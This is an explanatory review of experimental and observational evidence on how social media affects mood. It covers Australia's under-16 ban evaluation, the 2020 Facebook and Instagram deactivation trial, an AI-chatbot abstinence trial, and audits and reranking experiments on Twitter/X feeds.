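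When people give up social media one by one, they lose company as well as the feed, so studies of them measure both losses together. A national withdrawal can help separate the two because friends leave together. In eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), one child reported feeling less left out because more friends now had no social media. A parent described a 14-year-old who left Snapchat when the law changed and enjoyed being off it, but went back after being excluded by friends who were still there or had returned.

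eSafety is running the evaluation itself, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its main academic partner and 11 outside experts as advisers. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) describes the plan. Just before the law took effect, the team surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent, and it will survey them again over two years. It asks about wellbeing, distress, sleep, self-esteem, family conflict and exposure to harm online. With permission, it also links the answers to school test results and to records of medical visits and prescriptions.

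eSafety has a conflict of interest because it is evaluating a law that it also enforces. To limit this, it has separated its researchers from its enforcement staff, and its academic partners may publish whatever they find. The shrinking sample is harder to fix. The team expects to lose about half of the participants at each wave and to have only 450 to 560 families by the end. At the start, only 283 children were in the part of the study that links to health records, and by the end of May 2026 only 127 still had the app that records how they use their phones.

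### The first three months

The follow-up in March and April 2026 covered 803 children aged 10 to 15 who had also answered the first survey:

| | Nov–Dec 2025 | Mar–Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Average wellbeing score (higher is better) | 18.4 | 18.0 |
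| Average distress score (higher is worse) | 11.4 | 10.0 |

Most children kept their accounts. Half of those who still had accounts said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or older. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that a separate University of Newcastle study of 408 adolescents found more than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account. Social Media Today reports that platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, but one child can have accounts on several platforms, and some of those accounts may have been dormant.

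eSafety reports that wellbeing and distress did not change. For distress, this doesn't fit the printed averages. The questionnaire's scores span 24 points, and for a fall of 1.4 points among nearly 800 children to miss eSafety's threshold for significance, individual children's changes would need a standard deviation of roughly 15 points. That is hardly possible on a 24-point scale. Either distress fell, or one of the averages is wrong or scored differently from the other.

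Even if distress did fall, the law is unlikely to be the reason. The share of children with accounts fell by 10.3 percentage points. If the law helped only the children who lost their accounts, their distress would have had to fall by an average of nearly 14 points to lower the overall average by 1.4. The timing of the first survey is a more likely explanation. It took place at the end of the Australian school year, days or weeks before a ban that 43.8% of the children expected to affect them badly, so many may have been unusually tense.

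eSafety could also easily have missed a real benefit. If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.3 SD, a large effect, the average across all children would rise by only 0.03 SD. The smallest change in an average score that eSafety found significant was 0.09 SD. The three-month results are therefore much better evidence about enforcement than about social media and mood.

Some children also moved to other apps. Use of Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and children played online games and used messaging apps more often. The number who had used an AI chatbot in the past four weeks rose from 442 to 462, which could easily be chance. If these shifts grow, the evaluation will measure the effect of replacing restricted platforms with other apps, rather than the effect of going without.

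These were still the latest survey figures when EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) appeared in late October. The team had scheduled a six-month survey for June and July 2026 and a 12-month survey for November and December. Legal challenges to the rule were due for hearings in November.

### A country with no one left to compare

Better enforcement would make any effect larger, but it wouldn't show what caused a change in mood. The children are growing up during the study, and mental health often changes in adolescence. The law covers every state from the same day, so no Australian region can serve as a comparison group, as colleges that didn't yet have Facebook did. eSafety expects the evaluation to give "stronger evidence of contribution than definitive evidence of attribution".

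The team plans to compare children who lose their accounts with children who keep them. This brings back confounding that a national law might have avoided, because children who give up their accounts may have stricter parents, or friends who care less about social media, and either could affect their mood. The comparison also loses the main advantage of a simultaneous withdrawal, because some children left while their friends stayed.

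Older teenagers are a partial comparison group because the law doesn't apply to them. In the Newcastle study, daily social media use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. The gap between those changes may be a better measure of the law's effect on use than the fall alone. The comparison is weaker for mood, because a 16-year-old faces different exams and pressures from a 14-year-old and may have friends who lost their accounts.

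Other countries could provide the missing comparison. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar laws, according to Xinhua. If those laws take effect on different dates, and each country asks children the same questions beforehand, researchers could compare countries that have an age limit with countries that don't have one yet, much as Braghieri and colleagues did with colleges.

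## Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Colleges that got Facebook early differed from those that got it late, and Australia's age limit left no clean comparison group of children in the country. Assigning people at random avoids both problems. In the autumn of 2020, researchers paid thousands of American adults to stay off Facebook or Instagram, randomly chose who would stay off longest, and then asked everyone how they felt.

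*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the experiment, which was part of a partnership between Meta and outside academics to study the 2020 US election. Eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta. The academics took no payment and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block any result.

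### Why the comparison group also took a week off

Meta placed invitations at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users. People who clicked said how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts, and those who would accept $25 a week could join. The main analysis covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, who had all been spending more than 15 minutes a day on the platform.

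The team offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off for six weeks, from 23 September until the day after the election. It offered the other 73% $25 to stay off for the first week only. The six-week group was smaller because each person in it cost six times as much.

If the comparison group had carried on as usual, people who quit might have guessed that they were supposed to feel better, and the comparison group, with nothing to do, might have been more likely to drop out. Having everyone leave for the first week reduces both problems. It also means that the experiment measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

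After the election, Allcott and colleagues asked people how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, on a scale from "never" (0) to "all of the time" (4). They reversed the scores for depression and anxiety, averaged the three answers and expressed the result in standard deviations. The survey ran from 4 to 18 November, so every answer covered a period that began at least a week after the comparison group had returned. The latest answers included two weeks when both groups were back, which probably made the measured effect a little smaller.

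### Correcting for people who logged back in

On a typical day, 15% to 20% of the six-week group used the platform anyway, compared with about 90% of the comparison group. Leaving these people out would have spoiled the randomisation, because those who gave in may have been lonelier or more worried about the election than those who held out. Allcott and colleagues instead used the random offer of money as an instrument, much as the study of Facebook friends used rain:

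*effect of staying off = difference in mood between the groups ÷ difference in how far they stayed off*

Someone who never used the platform scores 1 for staying off, and someone who used it on as many days as the average comparison user scores 0. On Facebook, the offer of $150 raised this score by 0.871. The published effect of 0.060 SD is the difference in mood between the two groups divided by 0.871, so the difference itself was about 0.052 SD. The result applies to people who will leave for $150. It also assumes that the offer changed their mood only by keeping them off the platform, though the prospect of an extra $125 may have cheered some of them up by itself.

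### Slightly happier, on average

| Improvement, in SD | Facebook | p | Instagram | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 0.060 | <0.001 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| Happier | 0.064 | <0.001 | 0.044 | 0.030 |
| Less depressed | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.156 |
| Less anxious | 0.028 | 0.110 | 0.024 | 0.205 |

The printed figures imply 95% intervals of about 0.03 to 0.09 for the Facebook index and 0.01 to 0.07 for Instagram. Both estimates are small, and the Instagram one is less certain than its *p* value suggests. The team's preregistered analysis plan had 61 main outcomes, most of them political. Even if quitting affected none of them, about three would have had a *p* below 0.05 by chance. A q-value accounts for this by estimating the share of false positives among results at least as strong as a given one. The q-value was 0.002 for Facebook but 0.139 for Instagram, above the preregistered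 threshold of 0.05. A researcher interested only in mood could reasonably use the uncorrected *p* value, because the number of political outcomes in the plan doesn't affect whether Instagram makes people unhappy.

Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD (*p* = 0.002), while the estimates for older women and for men were less than half as large and not clearly different from zero. This fits a worry that press reports on Facebook's internal documents raised in 2021. But the team had not planned the comparison in advance, and a test for differences among the four age and sex groups gave a *p* of 0.062. On Facebook, the effects were larger among people over 35. The result for young women is a good reason to run another experiment on them, but it's too uncertain to treat 0.111 SD as the size of the effect.

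Leaving Facebook would move the median user from the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd, and so would leaving Instagram. Averaged over the three questions and both platforms, the change is as if 3.8% of people had answered "often" instead of "sometimes" when asked how often they felt happy. Psychological interventions such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD, according to a review of 419 trials that Allcott and colleagues cite. Leaving Facebook achieved 22% of that and leaving Instagram 15%. (The paper prints the two percentages in the wrong order, and Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* repeats the mistake.)

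### Where the time went

Over a quarter of participants let the researchers track which apps they used on their phones. Leaving Facebook cut their use of its app by 37 minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. About three-quarters of the freed time went to other apps, including 4 extra minutes on Instagram. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and moved all of that time to other apps. These figures exclude time on laptops and televisions, so some of the 9 minutes may have gone to other screens.

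The experiment therefore compares Instagram with whatever people opened instead. Suppose that Instagram lowers a user's mood by 0.10 SD and that the TikTok and YouTube videos that replace it lower mood by 0.06. The experiment would find an improvement of 0.04, close to the actual estimate, even though quitting Instagram without watching those videos instead would improve mood by 0.10. The experiment would also find an improvement of 0.04 if Instagram had no effect and the replacements raised mood by 0.04. Allcott and Gentzkow (2025), in *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, accept that an experiment restricting more apps could have found larger effects.

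Leaving Instagram improved people's mood even though they switched to other apps and spent no less time on their phones. This weakens the common explanation that social media made people unhappy mainly by keeping them from seeing their friends in person. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the effects come mostly from differences between these platforms and other apps. They can't say which differences matter, because deactivation removes the ranking, the adverts, the friends' photos and the groups all at once. A regulator who wants to know whether a new ranking harms people would need an experiment that changes only the ranking.

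### What ordinary correlations would have found

Most studies of social media and mood are correlational, meaning that researchers don't assign people to use social media or stop using it. One review that Allcott and colleagues cite included 226 such studies. To test how reliable these studies are, the team applied their two usual methods to its own data and compared the results with those from the experiment.

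Cross-sectional comparisons measure whether heavier users feel worse than lighter users at one point in time, after adjusting for recorded characteristics. Within-person comparisons follow the same people over time and measure whether they feel worse when they use the platform more. Both methods gave estimates that were biased in unpredictable directions. Some estimates had the wrong sign, so a researcher relying on them could have concluded that a platform was improving people's mood when it was making it worse.

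When the true effect of Facebook is small, other differences between heavy and light users can easily hide or exaggerate it. In an invented example, heavy use lowers mood by 0.06 SD. If the heavy users are mostly people with many friends, and this makes them 0.20 SD happier than light users, they will be 0.14 SD happier overall and Facebook will look beneficial. If they are mostly people who are out of work, and this makes them 0.20 SD unhappier, they will be 0.26 SD unhappier overall and Facebook will look more than four times as harmful as it is. Adjusting for friendships or employment helps only if researchers have measured them accurately.

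Following the same people over time controls for lasting differences between them, but not for anything that changes both their mood and their use of the platform in the same week. Someone with flu may feel terrible and spend days scrolling, and someone on holiday may feel happy and spend just as long posting photos. Mood can also affect use, since some people scroll more when they feel low and others stop posting.

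This test is more convincing than comparing an experiment with correlational studies done elsewhere, because the people, the questions and the period were the same. The two kinds of estimate may still measure slightly different things. Heavy and light users can differ by years of habit, while the experiment changed five weeks of use. That could explain some differences in size, but it is a less natural explanation for a reversed sign.

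Because the bias could make platforms look better or worse than they are, a regulator can't treat a correlation as an upper limit on the harm. More data wouldn't fix this. A company that matched a billion users' activity logs to their survey answers would get a very precise estimate, but it could still have the wrong sign.

### Who took part, and what they knew

Of the people Meta invited, about 0.2% on Facebook and 0.6% on Instagram were in the main analysis. Most of the rest never clicked on the invitation. Allcott and colleagues weighted the sample to match each platform's users on race, education, party and use of the platform, but weighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences. The $25 limit is a particular problem because it excluded people who would want $100 a week to give up Facebook. These people may well get more out of it, and some might feel worse without it.

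The weeks before a presidential election are also unusual. The comparison groups felt 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse in the survey just after the election than in September or December, so quitting may have helped by sparing people some of the campaign. But quitting did not help politically active users significantly more than others, and only about 6% of what people viewed on Facebook in 2020 was political.

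Participants also knew which group they were in. The comparison group's week off reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people who have just spent six weeks away have more reason to expect that it did them good. The effect on happiness was 0.053 points on the five-point scale, so about one person in twenty giving an answer one step happier than the truth could produce all of it. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that people seldom adjust their answers to suit researchers, but even rare adjustments may be enough to produce an effect this small.

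Dropout is a smaller worry. About 90% of the Facebook participants and 87% of the Instagram participants completed the final survey. The six-week groups were about two percentage points more likely to finish it, but correcting for this barely changed the results.

The experiment also took individuals off a platform their friends were still using. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that such trials are a poor test of whether social media has damaged teenagers' mental health, because the claimed damage comes from everyone joining and staying for years. A girl who has compared herself with influencers since she was 14 may keep doing so through three weeks offline. She may also feel excluded, like the Australian 14-year-old who went back to Snapchat. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) describes an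 experiment in which many US college students used platforms they wished did not exist. That would make sense if being the only one to leave is worse than staying.

Felton shows that small effects in these trials are compatible with large effects on a society, but not that the large effects exist. Removing a platform from everyone could also have a smaller effect than the trials suggest because, as Felton notes, people may get used to being without it and return to their earlier mood.

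### Trivial, or important across a population

*No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (Nicastro, 2025) reports the argument that the effects are trivial. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, told Nicastro that an effect should reach 0.21 SD before anyone treats it as more than statistical noise, and 0.41 SD before people might begin to notice it in their lives. He warned that a high proportion of nonsense relationships become statistically significant in large datasets. He also said the three questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety. *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests that the platforms may simply be useful for things like keeping in touch with friends, while causing a very modest annoyance.

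Ferguson's warning about nonsense relationships is a strong argument against correlational studies, where almost every variable is slightly related to every other. It is weaker against an experiment, because randomisation removes most of those relationships. Participants' expectations or the extra money could still bias the result, and nobody can be sure that this bias is smaller than 0.06 SD. The threshold for noticing an effect matters much less to a regulator than to someone deciding whether to delete an app.

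As in Facebook's 2012 experiment, the main reason to take the effects seriously is the number of users. If the result holds beyond the volunteers, raising everyone's mood by 0.060 SD on the bell curve used earlier would cut the share of people with "very low" affect from 5% to about 4.4%, or by some 6 million people in a population of a billion. Allcott and Gentzkow call the effects meaningful, though perhaps smaller than social media's fiercest critics might expect, and say that their co-authors disagree about how far the findings extend to other settings. Haidt and Rausch (2026), who are among the critics, argue from seven kinds of evidence that social media is not reasonably safe for children and adolescents, a group that this experiment left out.

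The Facebook result most likely means that leaving improved people's mood slightly on average. Whether that would justify any action also depends on what people lose by leaving, which a mood index doesn't measure. In an earlier trial, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left were happier and less politically polarised, but knew less about the news.

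### Smaller trials and larger effects

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimates ranged from 0.02 SD in a trial with 151 people to 0.47 SD in one with 140. The average, weighted toward the more precise trials, was 0.11 SD, nearly twice the Facebook result. Small trials may be more likely to be published when their results are striking, but participants in some of them also had to give up all social media, which left fewer apps to switch to.

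Reviews of such trials disagree. May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, combined ten trials with 1,491 participants in total, about a twelfth of the number who finished the Facebook experiment. They found that depression symptoms improved by 0.25 SD (interval 0.10 to 0.41) after adjusting for publication bias. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) covered trials of complete breaks and, according to PsyPost, found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction.

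The reviews also disagree about whether longer breaks help more. In the review of complete breaks, four weeks helped no more than one. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (*Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*) reanalysed 27 studies in which Ferguson had found no overall effect, and objected that Ferguson had not considered how long each intervention lasted. Such disagreement is unsurprising if the true effect is near 0.06 SD, because the confidence intervals in the seven earlier experiments were 0.28 SD wide on average. A typical trial was too imprecise to distinguish an effect of that size from zero or from one three times as large.

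Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, used the same design with chatbots. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning about half to 14 days and the rest to one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group (*p* = 0.028), and that group also reported seeing more people in person. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the effect, if real, doesn't depend on people treating it as a companion.

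The trial found no significant change in emotional state, but it was far too small to rule one out. Zhao and colleagues chose the sample size to detect effects of 0.3 SD. Two weeks after the trial ended, the estimate for emotional state was an improvement of 0.076 SD, with an interval of about −0.07 to 0.22, which easily includes the Facebook result. Uneven dropout also weakens the finding on loneliness, since 86% of the 14-day group completed the trial's final survey but only 74% of the comparison group did. If the people who dropped out of the comparison group were those whose loneliness was falling, the two groups' measured loneliness would have diverged even if giving up AI had no effect.

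Loneliness may have changed because of what people did instead. Some reported asking relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have put to ChatGPT, whereas people who left Facebook mostly opened other apps. Blocking 36 services at once made participants more likely to turn to other people. If the extension had blocked only ChatGPT, many would presumably have switched to Gemini, and the trial might have found no change in loneliness.

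## Auditing and reordering the Twitter/X feed from outside

To learn how a feed's ranking alone affects mood, researchers need people who stay on the platform but see the posts in a different order. Only the company can arrange this on its own servers. Although EU law now gives some outside researchers a claim to platform data, most have had to study feeds without the company's help.

Researchers outside a platform usually study its feed with an algorithm audit, which tests what the platform's algorithm shows to users. Most audits examine only the content. Two teams studying Twitter, which became X in July 2023, also asked users how the posts made them feel.

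### What outsiders can see of a feed

Many audits use sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate users. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used browsers programmed to open the homepage, search, watch videos and record every recommendation. Because researchers control everything a sock puppet does, they can make two accounts differ only in what they have watched. Any consistent difference in recommendations must then come from the viewing history.

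It is hard to make audit accounts behave like people. Tech Policy Press' *New Study Suggests Rightwing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* describes earlier audits whose accounts had no viewing history and so couldn't mimic a real user. In the new study, researchers instead trained 100,000 accounts by having them watch videos from a particular political ideology. But researchers still choose how the accounts behave, and that choice can affect the result.

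Two 2025 audits of YouTube seem to disagree about anger. In *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, Habib and Nithyanand (2025) reached the conclusion in their title using accounts that picked videos to match assigned emotional preferences. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) tracked emotions along chains of recommendations and found that anger fell, for both ordinary and short videos. The results could both be right, since repeatedly choosing angry videos may lead the algorithm to recommend more of them. The second paper takes the fall as evidence that the algorithm actively steers away from topics that make users angry. This overstates the finding, because if the chains started from videos angrier than most of YouTube, even random recommendations would have become less angry.

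Sock puppets also have no moods to measure. A clip of a last-minute goal delights one team's supporters and upsets the other's, but an automated account can record only that YouTube recommended it.

Real users can donate their data instead. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* mentions watch histories that survey respondents give to researchers. A watch history shows what a real person saw, but it mixes the algorithm's choices with the viewer's own, so a history full of gloomy videos may only mean that the viewer was already gloomy. It also leaves out videos that YouTube offered but the person didn't watch.

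Researchers can also read a company's code when the company discloses it, as *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024) notes in its list of audit designs. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. Knowing this helps explain why a tweet might rank highly, but it isn't enough to predict which tweets a particular user will get.

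A browser extension, a small program that a volunteer adds to a web browser, can copy the feed the volunteer would have seen and reorder it. Researchers can also ask the volunteer questions. The main limitation is that the extension doesn't reach the phone apps where most people scroll. It also attracts only people willing to let strangers record what they read.

### What Twitter's ranking selected in February 2023

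*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from the person's engagement-based feed and covered the screen while it did so. At the same time, the team collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in one shuffled list. For each tweet, they said how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel.

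Both sets of tweets came from the same person's feeds at the same moment, so the user's own anger can't by itself explain why one set was angrier. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for the engagement-based feed, in standard deviations of the ratings for the chronological one.

| | Emotion expressed in the tweet | Emotion the reader felt |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.47 | +0.27 |
| Sadness | +0.22 | +0.09 |
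| Anxiety | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Anger, political tweets only | +0.75 | +0.37 |

The engagement-based tweets also made readers happier, by 0.12 SD. Milli and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that platforms test whether their rankings bring users back and that pleasant feeds should do so. For the same reason they had predicted less anger, but they were wrong. Perhaps the ranking favoured tweets that provoked any strong reaction. A few months later, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that X's algorithmic feed contained 27% more posts from political activists, 22% more from entertainment accounts and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed. That mix could easily raise both anger and happiness.

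The overall effect of the engagement-based tweets on mood depends on how the emotions are weighted. If all four count equally, with the three negative ones reversed, mood drops by 0.09 SD. If happiness counts for as much as the three negative emotions together, the drop is 0.02 SD. Neither weighting is obviously right, so a regulator would need to choose one before seeing the results.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They rated the tweets chosen by engagement-based ranking slightly higher overall (0.06 SD) than those they would have seen without it, but they rated the political ones lower (−0.18 SD). Although users valued these political tweets less, Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with engagement-based ranking.

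In a further analysis, Milli and colleagues built a feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of about twenty. Readers felt happier and less angry, sad and anxious with these tweets than with the engagement-based ones. This result is partly built into the method, because people tend to want more of what has just cheered them up. The new feed was also less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the opposing political side.

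The main results are solid for the tweets that the team collected. GPT-4, a language model, judged the emotions expressed in the tweets much as the readers did, and every significant result remained significant after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. The participants were younger than American Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. Twitter had also used engagement-based ranking for years before the team collected the tweets. Some participants probably followed accounts because the algorithm had recommended them, and users may have learned to write what it promoted. The chronological feed therefore doesn't show what Twitter would be like without the algorithm, and the comparison may understate the algorithm's effect over the years.

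### From an angry tweet to an angry evening

The 0.27 SD increase in Twitter readers' anger is not directly comparable to the 0.06 SD improvement in mood from leaving Facebook, because the Twitter figure is based on the spread of ratings for tweets and the Facebook figure on the spread of mood between people over four weeks.

In an invented example, a person reads ten tweets from the chronological feed. One provokes anger that she rates 3 out of 4 and the other nine provoke none, so her average is 0.3. Ten tweets from the engagement-based feed include two such tweets, which doubles the average to 0.6, although she has read only one more infuriating tweet. Her ratings would be the same whether she forgot that tweet within a minute or brought it up at dinner.

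The survey also made people stop at every tweet, including some they would normally scroll past. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that a few memorable tweets may matter more than the average. An average per tweet also misses any effect of reading more tweets. If engagement-based ranking keeps someone on the site for an extra half hour, their total anger could rise even if each tweet were no more annoying than before.

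Asking people how a tweet made them feel also requires them to work out what caused the feeling. Someone who arrives irritated after a bad day may blame the tweet. Shuffling the tweets prevents this from favouring either feed, but the answers still don't measure how the person feels in general. To measure that, researchers would have to give people different feeds and ask about their feelings without mentioning any particular post.

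### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, came closer to this by changing what people saw. They ran their experiment on X in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. The 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who completed it had feeds that were at least 5% political, and had agreed to use X through a web browser for ten days.

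Whenever a participant opened the algorithmic feed, a browser extension sent the posts to the team's server. A program picked out the political posts, and the language model GPT-3.5 checked each one for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About a third of political posts were hostile, which was roughly one in ten of all posts.

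For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it changed the feeds of randomly chosen participants in two parallel experiments:

- In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts down. The distance was the post's position times its score times ten, so a post in third place that expressed four of the attitudes dropped by 120 places. Participants could still reach it by scrolling far enough.
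- In the second, with 529 people, the extension inserted hostile posts near the top. These came from the feeds of other participants on the same political side.

Each experiment had its own control group, whose posts went through the same process but came back in their original order, so everyone had the same delay of about three seconds. Hostile posts fell by 91% in the first experiment and rose by 23% in the second. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that users couldn't notice the reordering. In a survey at the end, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, and the rest guessed at changes the team hadn't made. This is an advantage over the deactivation trials, where everyone knew whether they had left.

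The extension measured feelings with surveys in the feed, which looked like posts with a yellow background. Some asked how warmly the person felt towards the other party. Others asked how angry, sad, calm or excited the person felt, on a slider from "none at all" (0) to "extremely" (100). The slider started empty and showed no number, so that it wouldn't suggest an answer. Each participant answered about 13 of these emotion surveys over the ten days.

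The 2024 preprint gives these changes relative to the control groups:

| In-feed answer, 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts | 95% interval | More hostile posts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | −5.05 | −7.68 to −2.42 | +5.13 | 2.05 to 8.22 |
| Sad | −3.68 | −6.42 to −0.94 | +4.38 | 1.00 to 7.76 |

Five points is a fifth of the distance between "a little" angry and "moderately" angry. Calm and excitement didn't change significantly in either experiment. This fits the view that positive and negative affect are separate dimensions, but the surveys may have been too imprecise to detect a small change in calm.

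In a survey the day after the experiment, participants showed no significant effect on any of the emotions. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Its abstract reports the same number of participants and a shift of two points towards or away from the other party. In an article about the published study, Piccardi (2025) wrote that reordering the posts had affected people's emotions too.

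The preprint reports no significant change in how often people visited X, how long they stayed or how much they liked and reposted. This is only weak evidence that a company could make the change without losing engagement, because even large differences weren't statistically significant. In the second experiment, the control group reposted 0.52% of posts, while participants shown more hostile posts reposted 1.07%, and this difference wasn't significant.

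### What the in-feed surveys caught

The two experiments changed anger by almost exactly the same amount, although one changed the feed far more. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would have been hostile. A 91% cut removes about 15 of these, while a 23% increase adds about four. If anger depended on how many hostile posts people read in a day, the cut should have had a much larger effect than the increase.

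The position of the surveys may explain this. In the first experiment, the extension picked a hostile post at random and placed the survey directly after it. People in the control group therefore answered just after scrolling past a hostile post, and people in the treatment group answered at the same point in the feed with that post gone. In the second experiment, the survey came directly after the inserted post or, in the control group, after the place where it would have gone. Both experiments therefore compared answers given just after a hostile post with answers given without one, and both found a difference of about five points. (The inserted posts also came from the 100 highest-scoring ones available, so four of them may have been as upsetting as a larger number of ordinary hostile posts.)

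If this is right, five points is the peak effect, not the average over an evening's scrolling. Participants spent about 44 minutes a day on X. Even if the extra hostile posts raised their anger by five points throughout that time, and the increase disappeared when they closed the tab, their average over 16 waking hours would rise by 5 × 44 / 960, or about 0.2 points out of 100. If the increase lasted all day, the average would rise by five points. The study can't distinguish between these cases because participants reported their momentary feelings only while they were on X.

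Piccardi and colleagues suggest that the final survey found no emotional effects because they were short-lived, but the wording of the question makes this less convincing. Participants reported how often they had felt each emotion "while reading social media like Twitter/X last week", the same week in which they had given angrier or calmer answers in the feed. An accurate answer should therefore include feelings that ended when they closed the tab.

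One possible reason for the mismatch is that people forget small changes in feeling. The final question also had only five answers, from "never" to "all the time", and asked how often people felt angry, not how angry they felt. Participants may have been thinking of Instagram or TikTok, which the extension hadn't changed. Or the in-feed surveys may have caught only brief peaks after hostile posts, and these peaks were too rare to change anyone's impression of the week.

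A company could use in-feed surveys to check a new ranking, but it should place them at random points in the feed, not directly after the posts it changed. It should also survey some people again an hour or two after they leave, which it could do with a phone notification.

### From hostile posts to the whole feed

In one study, engagement-based ranking selected angrier and more hostile tweets than a chronological feed would have shown. In the other, hostile posts made people angrier as they scrolled. Together, these results make it likely that Twitter's ranking increased users' anger while they were reading.

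These findings don't show that X's algorithm worsened mood overall. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile political posts, while the algorithm continued to choose everything else, including the entertainment that may have cheered people up. They also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. The algorithm may therefore have promoted hostile posts mainly because it promoted political posts in general.

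Gauthier and colleagues compared the whole algorithmic feed with the whole chronological one. X lets users switch between them, so the team could run a randomised experiment without the company's cooperation or a browser extension. In the summer of 2023, they paid people to stay on one feed or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Between 85% and 89% kept to their assigned feed.

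Neither switch had a significant effect on wellbeing, which the survey measured with questions about satisfaction with life:

| | Change in wellbeing | 95% interval implied by the *P* value |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological users switch to the algorithm | −0.033 SD | −0.10 to 0.04 |
| Algorithm users switch to the chronological feed | −0.010 SD | −0.05 to 0.03 |

The second result is precise enough to suggest that quitting the algorithmic feed probably didn't improve life satisfaction by more than about 0.03 standard deviations among the roughly three-quarters of participants who had been using it. Quitting the feed could still have changed how angry they felt while scrolling, because life satisfaction varies less from day to day than emotions do.

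Switching the algorithm off also doesn't undo its effect on which accounts people follow. In the experiment, people who moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, and people who moved away from it kept following the same accounts. A chronological feed made up of accounts the algorithm once recommended may irritate people about as much as the feed it replaces.

This may also help explain the results of a larger trial from the 2020 US election. Working with Meta, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for up to three months. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the switch changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

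The X experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is compatible with that result, although an expert writing for Science Media Centre Spain saw it as a direct challenge. Putting the newest posts first removes some hostile posts, brings in others and changes much else, so its effects may cancel out. Piccardi's team moved only the hostile posts, a narrower change that they chose because they expected it to matter.

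### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings at once. A browser extension changed volunteers' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from autumn 2024 to early 2025. Two rankings moved constructive posts up, and one of those also moved toxic posts down. Another two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties or that people on both sides would probably value. The fifth added news from reliable sources. Including the control group, 9,386 people took part.

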